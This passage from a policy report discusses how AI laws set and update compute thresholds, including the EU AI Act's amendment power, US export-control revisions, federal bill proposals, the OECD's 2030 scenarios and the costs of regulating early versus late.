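The power to correct a bad threshold helps only if the regulator uses it. Under the fairly strong wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators as the technology develops. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the AI Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The European Parliament and national governments have three months to object to an amendment and can extend that by another three, so a change could take effect much sooner than a new law.

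Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* on 9 April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, although experts and EU governments had asked it to. Tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had used its power to change it.

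The delay is understandable. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of covered models but make it easier for an efficient, dangerous one to escape regulation. Lowering it would do the reverse. Companies that had planned around the old number would object to either change. The Commission also has few people to spare. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 40 models qualified, the unit would have less than one person for each.

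The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", which lets it put off the decision. Legislators can set a deadline instead. One of the 2026 amendments to the Act, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers high-risk systems already subject to other product-safety laws and requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027. A similar deadline for the compute threshold would at least force the Commission to decide.

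California's review is still untested. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's figures on training compute came out. The recommendations should show whether officials favor a new number or a different kind of threshold. Bommasani and colleagues had advised lawmakers to provide for both kinds of change, because updating a number doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing.

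American officials did use their power to revise export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800, a version with slower connections that stayed just within the limit. In October 2023 the department replaced the connection test, which had proved a poor measure, with new limits based on processing power and how densely a chip packs it. It didn't need a new statute to do so. The department had strong reasons to act, since it could see which product was getting around its rule and it treated the matter as a national security issue. When a compute threshold slowly loses its value, there is no such obvious moment for a regulator to act.

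### Proposals in Washington

American federal proposals rely heavily on the older approach of setting thresholds by training compute. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill includes a threshold of 10²⁵.

Other proposals would leave more to a body that can change the rules. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition. An article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government supervisor. Wall Street has had such bodies for decades. The rules would bind every frontier developer,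 and developers could appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The article reports that the executive branch is considering the idea.

A self-regulatory organisation would regulate by company, under rules that can change quickly. It could hire people from the industry who understand the methods, though they might go easy on their former colleagues. The Lawfare article argues that careful rules about governance and the supervisor's role can limit this risk, but much would depend on details that earlier proposals left out.

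The executive branch already acts without a detailed statute. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models using criteria it has not specified. If so, companies face the kind of uncertainty that Leicht expected from a vague conditional rule. Lawmakers may therefore be choosing between a law with imperfect triggers and executive decisions without published triggers.

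### Planning for several futures

A drafter who can't predict AI's development can still check how a bill would perform in several versions of it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, offers four in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the working paper, define them by what AI can do in 2030:

- If progress stalls, AI does many tasks that take people hours, but it needs a lot of help and is still unreliable.
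- If progress slows, it handles clearly defined tasks that take hours or days, and people review its important decisions.
- If progress continues, it completes many professional tasks that take a month, with people setting general directions and limits.
- If progress accelerates, it matches or exceeds people at most or all mental work, though robots still mostly lag behind.

Hobbs and colleagues do not assign probabilities, because they found too little evidence to rule out any of the four. Their evidence ended in October 2025, and the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 12 points between November 2025 and September 2026. A plateau at the 2025 level, as the paper describes, is therefore no longer realistic, though progress could still stall at a higher level.

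A bill might require three months of government testing before any AI model is released. If progress stalls, the tests would soon repeat what officials already know. If progress continues at its current pace, they may catch serious problems, provided that the government has enough testers. If it accelerates, the greatest risks may come from models that companies use internally for months before asking to release them. The bill therefore looks good mainly if progress continues without accelerating. Trained evaluators and a working system for incident reports would be useful in all of these cases.

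Sarma and colleagues divide policies in much the same way. They consider investments in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI and the tracking of its progress worthwhile on any timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense mainly if advanced AI is coming soon, and officials who propose them should state that assumption. Britain's Government Office for Science has also published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of scenarios that officials can use to test policies.

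The OECD's classes are more useful for deciding how much to prepare than for drafting a law's scope, because they describe how capable AI becomes and mostly leave open how developers get there. AI might learn to do month-long tasks through enormous training runs, which a compute threshold would cover, or through small models that reason for a long time, which it would not cover. A bill therefore has to pass tests for both the pace of progress and the method of development.

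### The cost of waiting and the cost of a wrong law

Governments can lose options while they wait for a clearer picture. Barnett (2026) argues this in *The Closing Window* by comparing training a model with running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy. A government can therefore stop a dangerous model much more easily before the model exists.

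Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how hard they are to reverse. A government can overcome a company's political influence or a rival state's refusal to allow inspections. It would struggle to find chips that have already spread around the world, and it can hardly withdraw a more efficient algorithm once researchers know it. Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do once it is trained. Legislators can't use points of no return as triggers if they can't see them. Barnett concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open, by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centres and requiring companies to report what their models can do.

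This plan also assumes that training dangerous models will continue to require large numbers of advanced chips, and Barnett accepts that a much more efficient paradigm could make the plan obsolete. The plan also imposes burdens, including location-tracking hardware and limits on direct sales to small buyers. But if the assumption is wrong, governments will have paid for an inventory of chips that they didn't need, which is a smaller mistake than banning the wrong kind of model.

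The harms of acting on a mistaken view of AI are harder to see. Sarma and colleagues mention paperwork that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, barriers to open models, limits on AI tools that defenders need, and research that people never begin. They also warn that the possibility of a catastrophe can seem to justify almost any precaution. Bommasani and colleagues add that early policy choices tend to last, which favours adopting good rules early but also makes bad ones more harmful.

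Whether it is worth passing a law early depends on how quickly mistakes can be corrected, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is an even chance that a proposed law rests on a wrong assumption about AI. If the assumption is right, the law prevents a disaster that would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. If it is wrong, the law prevents nothing and costs companies $1 billion a year until someone fixes it. Passing the law now instead of in two years has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 2 × 1% × $100 billion, or $1 billion. (This leaves out the ordinary costs of a correct law and assumes that waiting two years would reveal whether the assumption is right.) The expected cost of a mistake is $0.5 billion for each year that it lasts. Acting early is therefore worthwhile if the legislature or regulator can correct the law in less than two years, but not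 if correction takes five.

Nobody knows the chance of a disaster, and anyone can strengthen the case for acting early by assuming a higher one. Legislators have more control over how long a mistake lasts. They can give a regulator the power to replace a failed threshold, set a deadline for its decision, and pay for enough staff to do the work. They can also make part of the law expire unless they renew it, though if the vote comes during a plateau in AI progress, they might let that part lapse just before AI begins to advance again.
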